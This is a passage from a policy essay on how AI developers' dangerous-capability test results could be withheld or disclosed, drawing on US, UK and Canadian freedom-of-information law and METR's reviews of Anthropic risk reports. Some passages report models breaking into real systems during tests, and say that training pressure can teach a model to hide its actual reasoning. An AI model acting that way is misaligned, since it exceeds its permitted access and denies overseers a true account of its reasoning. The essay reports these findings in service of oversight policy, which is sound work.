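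A developer that makes the mosaic argument should have to identify the pieces, including any that are already public, and tell the reviewer what they reveal together. It should then withhold only the pieces it must to prevent the harm. Without these limits, the argument could justify withholding almost any fact, because almost any fact could be part of a larger picture.

A reader can now ask an AI model to assemble scattered facts, which once took a patient expert, so combinations of published facts are more dangerous than they used to be. But if a public model can already assemble the same information from other sources, withholding the developer's pieces achieves little. The pieces may also come from different companies, with one publishing its task list and another its prompts. Both companies might miss the problem, so the regulator, which would hold both indexes, should be able to ask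 one company to withhold a passage that would be harmless by itself.

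## Testing a claim of commercial confidentiality

Much of a dangerous-capability test file would be useless to an attacker, so a developer that wanted to withhold that material would have to argue that publishing it would hurt its business. Governments often hear this argument when someone asks to see information that a company has sent them. American, British and Canadian law each treat the argument differently, and a legislature that copied one of them for AI would settle many disputes in advance.

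### From substantial harm to customary secrecy

For 45 years, a US agency that withheld records under Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, generally had to show that releasing them would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain in future. The D.C. Circuit set this rule in *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), after a conservation group requested the financial records of companies that ran concessions in national parks.

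A later dispute over food stamps depended on whether disclosure would cause "substantial" harm. The *Argus Leader*, a newspaper in South Dakota, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received through the programme. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts that the trial judge thought release would probably cause the shops some commercial harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, so a trade association of grocers took the case to the Supreme Court.

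In 2019 the Court ruled for the grocers, six to three, and dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm. Commercial information is now confidential at least when it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it under an assurance of privacy, according to the US Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

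Under *National Parks*, a developer that had to submit a test result would have needed to explain how a rival could use it. Under *Argus Leader*, it would only have to show that it kept such results private and that officials had promised to do the same. The *Argus Leader* test is a poor model for a disclosure law because a developer could satisfy it by never publishing anything.

### How much harm is enough in the United States

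The newspaper made its request before the foreseeable harm rule of 2016 took effect, so the Supreme Court did not consider that rule. The federal appeals court in New York considered it three years after the Supreme Court's decision. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for records on Exondys 51, Sarepta's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The agency's reviewers had unanimously advised against approving the drug because of deficiencies in Sarepta's two studies, which involved the same twelve patients. A senior official overruled them. The FDA gave Seife about 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the study reports.

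Seife accepted that the redacted passages fell within Exemption 4, so the dispute was about whether disclosing them would cause harm. A judge in California had held in another case that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. On that view, every disclosure is harmful because it makes a private fact public. In *Seife v. FDA*, Judge Chin (2022) rejected this reading because it would leave the 2016 rule without any effect, and held that the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests.

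The FDA met that standard fairly easily. Sarepta's chief of staff, who was not a scientist, explained in sworn statements how rivals could use the study details to design their own trials, run comparisons against Exondys 51 and guess what Sarepta would measure next. One of Seife's witnesses conceded that the study results had a "small incremental value to competitors". The court treated this as further evidence of harm, since whatever helped Sarepta's competitors would hurt Sarepta. It also refused to weigh the benefit to public health, because Exemption 4 has no exception for it.

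An AI developer could probably produce similar evidence about almost any technical detail of its tests. Under the rule, however, an agency's claim does fail if the agency offers no proper evidence. *Court opinions issued Aug. 5, 2022* (Blutstein, 2022) reports that, on the day of the *Seife* decision, a judge in Washington rejected the Department of Agriculture's Exemption 4 claim over records of meat and poultry plants in the early months of COVID-19 because the department had submitted no admissible evidence to support it.

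Courts still disagree about the details. Castellano (2022), a government-contracts lawyer, found deepening divides between trial judges in Washington, New York and the western states. In a later case, Tyson, the meat company, had given the government a product's emissions data and the accounting method behind them. According to a summary by law.co, the court considered both confidential because Tyson had kept them strictly secret internally. The court also emphasised that the product was built on this information, which it contrasted with tangential information about how a product performs. A developer could use that contrast to justify withholding its testing methods, but it would help less with a score, which describes performance.

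### Evidence from the company itself

Section 41, which covers information supplied in confidence, is one of the two main grounds on which British authorities can withhold a company's information. The exemption is absolute, but the authority still has to consider the public interest, because the courts do so when they decide whether to enforce a confidence. If the arguments for secrecy and release are equally strong, the authority can withhold the information under section 41, whereas under the ordinary public interest test it would have to release it.

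Section 43 protects trade secrets without proof of harm. It protects other information only if disclosure would, or would be likely to, harm someone's commercial interests. Both kinds are subject to the public interest test. Under the ICO's guidance, information is a trade secret only if people in the trade do not generally know it, its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A tribunal in 2010 thought the term suggested "something technical, unique and achieved with a degree of difficulty and investment". A method that engineers spent months developing to get the best performance out of a model might qualify, but the resulting score almost certainly would not.

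Unless the information is a trade secret, the authority normally needs evidence from the company that disclosure would cause harm. Derry City Council argued that releasing its agreement with Ryanair would harm the airline, but it had not asked Ryanair. The tribunal said it could imagine why an airline might fear disclosure of its contracts, but it refused to speculate about this case. The ICO expects authorities to consult the company in all but the most exceptional cases, and not to claim harm on behalf of a company that has no concerns.

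The company's evidence must also be specific. In the Hartlepool airport case, the tribunal gave the example of a widget manufacturer, which could not justify withholding a document just by saying that widgets are a competitive business. It might succeed by showing that the document revealed a cheap way of making them that its rivals did not know. A developer would likewise have to identify what a rival could learn from a passage and how the rival could use it. The developer also could not withhold a whole document because parts of it were confidential. When Channel 4 tried to withhold its whole distribution agreement with Sky, the tribunal insisted on separating the clauses that the broadcaster could release from those it could not.

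Commercial information usually becomes less sensitive with time, but not always. In one case, the tribunal accepted that a leisure company's business plan was as sensitive at the time of the hearing as when the company wrote it, because it revealed how the company allocated its resources. By the same reasoning, a test score might lose its commercial value when the next model comes out, while a method the developer still uses would not.

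Even when commercial harm is proven, the public interest can still justify disclosure. The ICO recognises a strong public interest in information that helps protect people from unsafe products. It also recognises a public interest in fair competition, which suffers if one company has to reveal its secrets and its rivals do not. A law that applied to every frontier developer would reduce this concern about competition.

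### Merck's drug file

Section 20 of Canada's *Access to Information Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985) protects some company information without proof of harm. Officials must withhold a company's trade secrets and any confidential commercial, scientific or technical information that it supplied and consistently kept confidential. They must also withhold other information if its release could reasonably be expected to cause the company material financial loss, damage its competitive position or interfere with its negotiations.

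In the leading case, Health Canada planned to release parts of the file that Merck had submitted to get the asthma drug Singulair approved, and Merck went to court to stop it. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against Merck six to three in 2012. TheCourt.ca's *Merck Frosst Canada Ltd. v. Minister of Health* (2012) explains that a company that opposes disclosure on grounds of harm must show "a reasonable expectation of probable harm". The likelihood must be well above a mere possibility but can be somewhat below 50%. Health Canada had required "immediate" and "clear" harm, which the Court considered too strict, according to the law firm Blake, Cassels & Graydon (2012).

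Merck's best argument was that a list of the published studies it had relied on might give competitors a head start, since only Merck knew which studies those were. The Court accepted that a compilation of public facts could be protected on this basis. A developer could make the same argument for a testing method that combined well-known techniques.

The trial judge sided with Merck and ruled that even a blank page was a trade secret, but Merck lost on appeal because it did not prove its claims. Health Canada gave precise references to the public sources of the information. Merck's written argument on confidentiality took up three short paragraphs, and Merck did not show how releasing the remaining passages would hurt it.

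Many companies do not try to prove their claims. *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (Re), 2022 OIC 22* (Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, 2022) dealt with a request for job-creation figures for projects that had received government assistance. The dispute came down to eleven companies. Only Toyota argued for secrecy, and the decision found that it did not meet the test. Placing the burden of proof on the company allows claims like these to be rejected with little work.

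Canada also has a special rule for product tests carried out by or for the government. Officials cannot withhold the results on any of these commercial grounds unless an outside client paid the government to do the testing. When they release test results, they must explain in writing how the tests were done. No court appears to have decided whether a dangerous-capability test counts as product testing. If it does, a government laboratory would have to release its scores unless another exemption applied, such as the one for national security.

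### Four items under three laws

Suppose a developer gives a public body a confidential report on a model that is already on sale. The report contains a dangerous-capability score, the method used to draw out the model's best performance, the amount of computing power used in training, and a critical finding by a private evaluator that the developer hired. None of the four would help an attacker, and the developer has published none of them. If somebody requested the report, the likely results would be:

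| Item | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Withhold if the developer customarily keeps such scores private and shows some use to rivals | Release, because rivals gain little and the public interest in safety is strong | Exempt if consistently kept confidential, but officials may release it for public safety |
| Method | Withhold | Withhold the details and release an outline | Withhold the details, but explain the method in general terms if the score is released |
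| Training compute | Withhold | Withhold the exact figure if the developer shows what rivals would learn | Withhold the exact figure |
| Critical finding | Uncertain, because courts may not accept harm from bad publicity | Release, without any trade secrets it contains | Exempt if consistently kept confidential, but officials may release it for public safety |

In the United States, two developers with identical scores could get different decisions because one had published its earlier scores and the other had not. In Canada, a developer might not have to meet the harm test in *Merck Frosst*, because confidential technical information is exempt without proof of harm. Officials may still release the information if the public interest in health, safety or the environment "clearly outweighs" the company's loss. They cannot use this power to release a trade secret, but British officials can release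 one if the public interest requires it.

Training compute is the developer's strongest confidentiality claim after the method. A rival could use the exact figure to estimate what the model cost and how efficiently the developer trained it. But the public may only need to know whether the figure exceeds a legal threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in SB 53. WeirFoulds' *How Is the Sausage Made?* describes a Canadian case about mislabelled sausages, in which a meat company could keep secret the weight of meat it received and produced, but not the relative values that government inspectors had calculated from them. An AI regulator could similarly confirm that a model was above the threshold without giving the number.

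The outcome for the critical finding would be different if a government laboratory had made it. The Supreme Court of Canada held that conclusions officials reach from their own observations are generally not information supplied by a company. In the sausage case, the judge went further and ordered the release of a corrective plan the company had written, because the plan largely reflected the inspectors' findings.

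An AI law would probably work best if it combined Canada's standard of harm, Britain's requirement that the company provide evidence, and a public interest test that also covers trade secrets. The American test gives the least protection against a developer that is habitually secretive.

### Rivals, bad publicity and lawsuits

Disclosure can cost a developer money without helping a competitor. Customers might leave after reading that a model gave dangerous answers, or somebody might use a test result to sue. All three countries accept harm from a rival's use of the information as a reason for withholding it, but they have been much more sceptical about these other harms.

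In *United Technologies v. Department of Defense* (2010), two makers of aircraft engines and helicopters tried to stop the release of government inspectors' criticisms of their quality control, fearing that competitors would show them to customers. The D.C. Circuit held that Exemption 4 does not protect against this kind of competitive harm, though it sent the case back because the documents might also reveal manufacturing techniques. The judges were applying *National Parks*, so the point is now less certain. The "commercial or financial interests" protected in *Seife* could be read to include avoiding lost sales. But in a 2023 case about suppliers of an execution drug, the D.C. Circuit held that information is not "commercial" merely because disclosing it would have commercial consequences.

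British law is more open to such claims in principle. The Department for Work and Pensions refused to name companies and charities that hosted work placements, arguing that naming them would lose them customers and donations. The Solicitors Journal reports that the Commissioner and the tribunal agreed that this would count as commercial harm, but found too little evidence that publishing the names would cause it. The ICO also accepts that unwarranted damage to a company's reputation can weigh against disclosure if the resulting loss of trade is clearly out of proportion to the benefits. An accurate report of a dangerous flaw would rarely cause such damage.

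The Canadian sausage company feared that news coverage would link it to horse meat. Inspectors had found that five of its "turkey" sausages contained only chicken, in the same study that found horse meat in another company's product. The judge accepted that this fear was more than speculation, but still ordered release because some time had passed, much of the earlier coverage had been fair, and the food agency agreed to attach a note making clear that the company had not committed fraud. The journalist who made the request waited three and a half years.

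A similar note resolved a dispute over crash tests in which researchers had deliberately misused child car seats. Transport Canada feared that people would think the seats were defective. It described the work as preliminary testing, which the special rule for product tests doesn't cover. In *Transport Canada (Re), 2025 OIC 24*, the Information Commissioner of Canada accepted that description but ordered full release, because the department still had to prove financial or competitive harm and had not. An AI law that exempted preliminary tests from automatic publication could likewise still require developers to prove such harm before withholding the results.

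Whether legal liability counts as commercial harm is less settled, and none of the leading cases was decided on that question. A damages award could be a "material financial loss" under the Canadian Act, but it might not qualify in Britain, where tribunals distinguish financial interests from commercial ones. A legislature should expressly exclude liability as a ground for withholding results, because a developer would most fear being sued where its own tests showed that it had known of a danger.

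An AI law could define commercial harm as an advantage that a competitor gains from using the information. This would exclude embarrassment, liability and sales lost because customers learned something true about the product. The US Supreme Court made much the same distinction in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, explaining that a company does not lose a trade secret when customers leave because they learn of a product's harmful side effect.

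### Pleading security and commerce together

A developer with a weak commercial claim might add a security claim. For example, its method for drawing out a model's best performance might help both a rival and a criminal. Under the UK Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on Brexit trade papers, *Department for Business and Trade v Information Commissioner*, a British authority could combine the commercial and security interests when weighing them against disclosure.

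Invented scores can illustrate the effect, although tribunals do not use them. Suppose the public interest in releasing the method scores 10, the security interest in withholding it 6 and the commercial interest in withholding it 5. If the tribunal compares each interest in withholding with the 10 separately, the authority must release the method. If it adds them, they total 11 and the authority can withhold it.

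The ruling has limits that a reviewer could enforce. The authority must first show that each exemption applies to the same piece of information, so it cannot combine two unproven harms to make a proven one. Combining exemptions also matters only for qualified exemptions, such as sections 24 and 43, because an absolute exemption like section 41 applies on its own. In the trade case, the tribunal added only the considerations that were not common to both exemptions. If 3 of the 5 points for commerce reflected customers leaving after a criminal attack already counted in the security claim, the total would fall to 8 and the authority would have to release the method.

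The majority (Sales and Burrows, with a third justice agreeing) thought that considering each interest alone would distort the picture of the public interest and force officials into "mental gymnastics". The dissenting justices replied that it was unusual for "two or more failures" to make a success. They noted that the Commissioner had handled more than 92,000 complaints since the Act took effect, apparently without any authority making this argument, and that even in this case the tribunal had raised it first. They expected authorities to use it regularly from now on, though seldom successfully, and thought it would make refusals harder to scrutinise.

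The dissent's concern applies more strongly to AI developers than to government departments, because security and commercial harms will overlap in many developers' test files and a developer has a financial reason to claim both. The majority was interpreting an Act that does not address the question, so a legislature can choose the other rule. If it lets harms under different grounds be added together, it should at least make the developer list the harms under each ground separately and identify any that appear twice.

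## Reviewing refusals and enforcing the duty

A developer can misdescribe a withheld passage however carefully the law defines the grounds for secrecy, and only someone who has read the passage can tell. Under FOI law, commissioners, tribunals and judges can check withheld passages. An AI law could also use a regulator, a panel of people with security clearance, or an outside evaluator under contract to the developer.

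### Five possible reviewers

| Reviewer | Independence | Expertise | Access to withheld text | Speed | Can it order release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court with closed inspection | Strong | Little in AI or biology | Full, if the judge asks | Often years | Yes |
| Information commissioner, then tribunal | Strong | Good on exemptions, little on AI | Full | Months, longer on appeal | Yes |
| Sector regulator | Fair, but it may grow close to the industry | Good, if it can afford specialists | Full, if developers must file | Months | If the law says so |
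| Security-cleared panel | Fair, but members may come from agencies that prefer secrecy | Strong on security | Full, including classified records | Months to years | If the law says so |
| Outside evaluator under contract | Depends on the contract | Strong on AI | Whatever the developer agrees to | Weeks to months | No |

In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that judges could not examine classified records to check whether the classification was justified if officials had followed the proper procedures. Congress responded by amending the law in 1974. According to the Department of Justice, the amendments required courts to decide FOI cases afresh and let them read withheld documents in private, including classified ones.

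A judge can also review the explanation in private. In *Hayden v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service*, the NSA gave the court secret affidavits instead of an itemised public list, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this because the list itself could have damaged security.

In a closed hearing, nobody who favours release hears the secret evidence. Britain partly solves this by making the Information Commissioner a party to tribunal appeals, so the Commissioner can attend the closed part. The Court of Appeal relied on this arrangement in *Browning* (2014) when it let a tribunal exclude a requester's lawyer. An AI law could go further by providing for an advocate with security clearance to argue for publication.

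The United States already has a security-cleared panel that reviews disputes over old classified documents, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from departments such as State, Defense and Justice. If an agency refuses to declassify a document, the requester can appeal to the panel, which can overrule the agency.

### How often reviewers overrule a refusal

Requesters who challenge a refusal on national security grounds in an American court succeed only about 5 to 6% of the time, according to *Tom Ginsburg on “Dis-informing the People’s Discretion”*, a University of Chicago Law School interview about a study by Ginsburg and Susan Nevelow Mart. Ginsburg said some of the information the courts protected did not seem to concern national security at all. He suspects that judges, like most people, are more likely to believe something if it is marked secret.

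Outcomes under other exemptions also favour the government. *Deferring to Secrecy* (Kwoka, 2013) points out that courts uphold FOI refusals substantially more often than they uphold agency decisions they are supposed to defer to.

These rates do not prove the judges were wrong, because agencies may mostly refuse for good reasons, and they often release records before a judge rules. The White House science office did so after Protect Democracy sued. A better test is whether the quality of an agency's evidence affects the result.

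*Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) graded agencies' court submissions in disputes over classified records. Courts upheld the government's claim 76.2% of the time even when the submissions were substandard, and quality had no statistically significant effect on who won, so the burden of proof made no detectable difference in those cases.

Perlin also describes a dispute that shows what judges can miss. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked the Defense Department for records on the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The case grew to 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages, so the court took the rare step of appointing a special master, an outside expert who works for the judge. The special master questioned a sample of the refusals, and the department then released many documents. One contained the text of an Associated Press news report, which neither the department's sworn statements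 nor its index had mentioned.

In a later case, a requester named Lardner argued that the FBI had wrongly processed 76% of the records at issue. The court agreed and called the bureau's index "inadequate", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Rare victories in recent FOIA cases raise questions about judicial deference*.

Kwoka blames habits that courts have developed only for FOI cases, such as accepting an agency's word on a point that decides the dispute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. But the federal appeals court in Chicago has since held that that ruling does not affect the weight it gives to agencies' factual statements in FOI cases, as Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seventh Circuit Declines to Apply Loper Bright* reports. An AI law should state that a developer's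 declarations get no presumption of good faith, because the developer has money at stake.

Reviewers who understand a document have less need to trust the person who wants it kept secret, and they seem more willing to disagree. EPA has rejected, at least in part, about 40% of the confidentiality claims it has decided. In its first two decades, the classification appeals panel released more text from roughly 70% of the documents it decided. These rates are not strictly comparable, because many of the panel's documents were decades old.

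Britain falls in between. The Commissioner handles about 4,500 complaints a year. Public authorities win most decisions, but requesters succeed at least partly in a substantial minority. Most appeals to the tribunal fail. Many complaints are about late responses, so these outcomes are weak evidence of how the Commissioner would handle a refusal to release a dangerous transcript.

### Delay

The special master in the *Washington Post* case reviewed the sample seven years into the litigation. In Britain, the journalist Rob Evans asked for Prince Charles's letters to ministers in 2005 and got them in 2015, after the Supreme Court overturned a government veto. American agencies had about 200,000 overdue FOI requests in September 2023, and the classification appeals panel has had a backlog of more than a thousand appeals.

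Outside evaluators work much faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, finished its first review of an Anthropic risk report in ten weeks. Even that can be slow compared with the pace of AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR judged it plausible that models from July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

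Fast reviews can also be less accurate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deciding whether a passage is dangerous takes less time than testing a model, but a reviewer still needs enough time to consult a specialist.

It would probably be best to divide the work among several bodies. A sector regulator would make the first decision on every claim and send passages withheld on public-safety grounds to a small security-cleared panel, including, for example, virologists and security researchers. Outside evaluators would give evidence, and a court would hear appeals. Developers could fund the system through fees, as large developers must do for New York's new AI office.

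### METR's contracts with developers

Nobody yet does this job under a law. METR's work for developers comes closest, and the terms of that work have changed considerably in about a year.

METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 omitted some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist" of facts that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm. Sato, who worked on the report, listed these redactions online and said they had not affected its conclusions.

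That October, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) went further. Anthropic had argued that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. It gave METR the report with and without redactions and asked for public comment on the redactions. Much as an FOI reviewer would, METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

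METR found the redactions "justified on balance". It also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about how its models differed, and Anthropic added a partial account. Anthropic could vet the review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, but made no changes.

The review also showed the value of letting reviewers ask questions. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can train a model to leave its actual reasoning out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

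METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about Claude Opus 4.6, assessed five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It accepted all five but thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. A commissioner with the same opinion could have ordered Anthropic to release that part.

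By May the marked redactions were gone, but the report covered in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out, and SB 53 also leaves such omissions unreviewed.

Even so, METR's access let it find an error in how Anthropic had reported its main evidence, a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had written that none of them believed the model met the threshold, but METR learned that one had never directly answered the question. Anthropic could have vetoed the review containing this finding, but did not.

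METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had a right to approve the report. But each could redact its own private information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions. Before approving the use of its information, any company could also have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR acknowledged that it needed good relations with the companies, contested relatively few redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A regulator would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

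On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot veto publication of the six-member team's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still redact private information, but METR may say whether it did and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text. The older terms applied a little longer to work already under way. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published five days after the announcement, that Anthropic could have vetoed that review.

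METR soon used its new right to disclose, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The new terms let METR warn readers that something important is missing, but they don't let it publish the missing text, and Anthropic doesn't have to prove that release would do harm. METR's staff are also less free to speak than outsiders, because its confidentiality policy, excerpted by METR (2026), bars them from commenting on developers on the basis of private information.

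Any reviewer that holds secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. *Expanding External Access* recommends precautions such as reading rooms on the company's premises and accounts that expire automatically. It also warns that an evaluator who works with several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

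### Confidential access or public evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would instead show this material to expert evaluators, who would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The paper says these evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

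Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants as much of the underlying evidence as possible to be public. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity about the risk that humans lose control of AI. Her main reason is that nobody yet knows how to measure this risk well. An auditor can check a company's accounts against accounting rules, but AI has no comparable rules, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgment.

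Cotra gives three benefits of publishing the evidence. Developers could copy one another's safety methods, which they find legally and socially difficult to share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less than the companies do from moving fast, could join the argument. Readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, omitted the prompts METR had used to analyse the transcripts.

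Cotra's and Anthropic's positions overlap, since Anthropic also expects evaluators to publish evidence. They differ most over information that would help a rival but not an attacker. Cotra has the better argument there, because outsiders can't check a judgment about a new kind of risk without seeing the evidence behind it. Her argument is weaker for a transcript about making a pathogen, because most readers couldn't assess it and it might help a few of them do harm.

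Under a law based on the burden of proof, the reviewer could read the whole file in confidence, and the developer would have to publish every passage for which it could not prove a ground for secrecy. Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators access but lets the company decide what the public sees.

Assembling the file for an outsider can also help the developer. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company noticed some that the search had missed, and these led it to a fourth case. A duty to file complete records would make developers do this kind of check routinely.

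### Signs of a bad refusal

Reviewers can look for signs of five common problems:

| Problem | What a reviewer might notice |
|---|---|
| Boilerplate reasons | The same wording appears beside different passages and would fit any company's model |
| Over-claiming | The developer drops claims once somebody checks them, or has withheld text that is already public |
| Stale results | The developer has replaced the model by the time the results appear |
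| Findings left unwritten | The scores and logs exist, but nobody recorded what they meant |
| Tests not run | A well-known risk has no test, or testing stopped soon after a worrying result |

Reviewers can catch over-claiming with little work by checking a random sample of passages. If a developer has wrongly withheld 10% of its passages, a reviewer who checks 30 at random has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one of them. A developer that failed the check would have to go through the whole file again.

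Findings that a developer never wrote down and tests it never ran are harder to deal with, because the reviewer has no document to read. A disclosure law could even encourage developers to record less and test less.

### Does disclosure discourage records and tests?

Politicians and officials have long complained that FOI law makes people afraid to write things down. Tony Blair, whose government passed the UK Act, later called himself a "nincompoop" for passing it. Research has found little firm support for the complaint. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London studied the Act's effect on central government in 2010 and found few signs that records had become worse. Officials generally thought that having no record would cause them more trouble than having to release one. In 2012 a committee of MPs could not conclude with certainty that the Act had had a chilling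 effect. But such an effect is hard to detect, because people rarely admit to avoiding records and there is no trace of notes they never wrote.

Researchers have better evidence from the US Federal Reserve. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity, especially among newer members, but those members also came better prepared. Hansen and his colleagues thought the benefit probably outweighed the harm.

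Companies have more to fear from records than officials do, because a record can be used against them in a lawsuit. General Motors took years to recall cars with faulty ignition switches. A lawyer it hired to investigate reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. GM had also trained staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports, even though no FOI law applied to its files.

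An AI developer would find it hard to avoid recording raw results, because software runs most dangerous-capability tests and logs them automatically, and the developer needs the logs to improve the model. Interpretations are much easier to keep off the record, since an employee who finds a score alarming can say so only in a meeting. A law should therefore require a named person to sign a written interpretation of each test, and should protect staff who record that they disagree with it.

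Studies of FOI law are much less informative about tests that nobody runs. A council cannot easily avoid knowing which vehicles it owns, whereas a developer can often choose not to find out what its model can do. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2012) use economic theory to argue that companies have less incentive to investigate a product's risks if they must disclose whatever they find. When disclosure is voluntary, customers may suspect that a silent company is hiding a bad result, which gives it a reason to run the test and publish a good one. Compulsory disclosure weakens that incentive because silence then suggests that the company does not know the risks.

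METR has acknowledged that disclosure rules could lead developers to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. Developers have other reasons to test, since they need to know how well their safeguards work and the EU requires evaluations of the most capable models. But the danger that they will avoid testing is serious enough that a duty to disclose should come with a duty to test for each main risk.

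The regulator should also be able to commission a test when a developer has run none or stopped testing early. Lower penalties for problems that a developer finds and reports itself would also help. The EPA reduces or waives part of its fines for companies that find their own violations through audits, then promptly report and correct them.

### Deadlines, orders and penalties

To make deadlines enforceable, the law should let a requester complain as soon as one passes, as South Africa's does. If the refusal notice is missing or boilerplate, the law could give the developer a week to publish the passage or provide a proper reason.

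A regulator can also be late, as EPA has been. Releasing the disputed text automatically would punish the company for the regulator's delay and could make dangerous information public. The law could instead require the developer to publish a factual summary that the regulator had approved, and require the regulator to decide pending claims about the newest models first.

Developers should also have to stand by the reasons in their notices. In most American administrative cases, the *Chenery* rule limits courts to the reasons an agency gave when it made its decision. In FOI cases, however, agencies can usually raise new exemptions after a requester sues. Public Citizen's *Margaret Kwoka’s new article on the Freedom of Information Act* introduces Kwoka's article, which discusses that rule and argues that litigation fails to check agency secrecy adequately. An AI law could bar late commercial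 claims, but it should still allow late public-safety claims, just as it should not let those claims lapse automatically.

The reviewer needs the power to order release. Orders should normally take effect after a short pause, perhaps 30 days as at the EPA, so that the developer can appeal. The appeal court should have its own deadline. Otherwise, a developer could appeal every order and keep each result secret until the model was obsolete.

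Fines must exceed what a developer gains by withholding results. If hiding a bad result for six months protects $50 million in sales, a developer might reasonably choose to pay California's maximum fine of $1 million. A daily penalty would remove the benefit of waiting. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, allows penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be about $2.7 million a day.

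When a record is missing, an order to release it achieves nothing. The reviewer could instead draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. The US Commerce Department can do this in disputes over unfairly cheap imports if a foreign exporter doesn't cooperate with its requests for information. An AI regulator could presume that a model had reached a danger threshold and require the matching safeguards until the developer showed otherwise.

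This remedy does not require publishing any secrets, and it gives the developer a strong reason to test. It should apply only if the developer has run no test, kept no record or refused to let the reviewer read the file. It should not apply to a developer that shows the reviewer everything and loses an arguable claim, because that developer has hidden nothing.

Deliberate destruction of records calls for a stronger penalty. British law makes it a crime to destroy or conceal a requested record to prevent its release. In 2020 a court fined a former town council clerk £400 for deleting a requested recording of a meeting. A £400 fine would not deter a frontier developer, so an AI law would need much larger fines and personal liability for the executives responsible. It would also have to specify how long developers must keep their test files, since SB 53 requires them to keep only the unredacted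 versions of what they publish.

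## A worked case: the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic refused to give a committee of British MPs the evidence it had removed from METR's report on Anthropic's research. The committee has published that day's letters, so outsiders can judge the refusal step by step. No disclosure law required Anthropic to justify the refusal, so failing a step would be a breach only under a law that put the burden of proof on developers.

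The report measures how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. Developers track this as a dangerous capability because models that help build their successors could advance faster than people can check them. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", with two conditions. Anthropic's models must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work. AI, rather than extra computing power, must also be a plausible cause.

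The case is more useful for judging commercial reasons for withholding evidence, which developers can give for almost any test. It is a poor guide to transcripts about pathogens, because its evidence does not concern weapons.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

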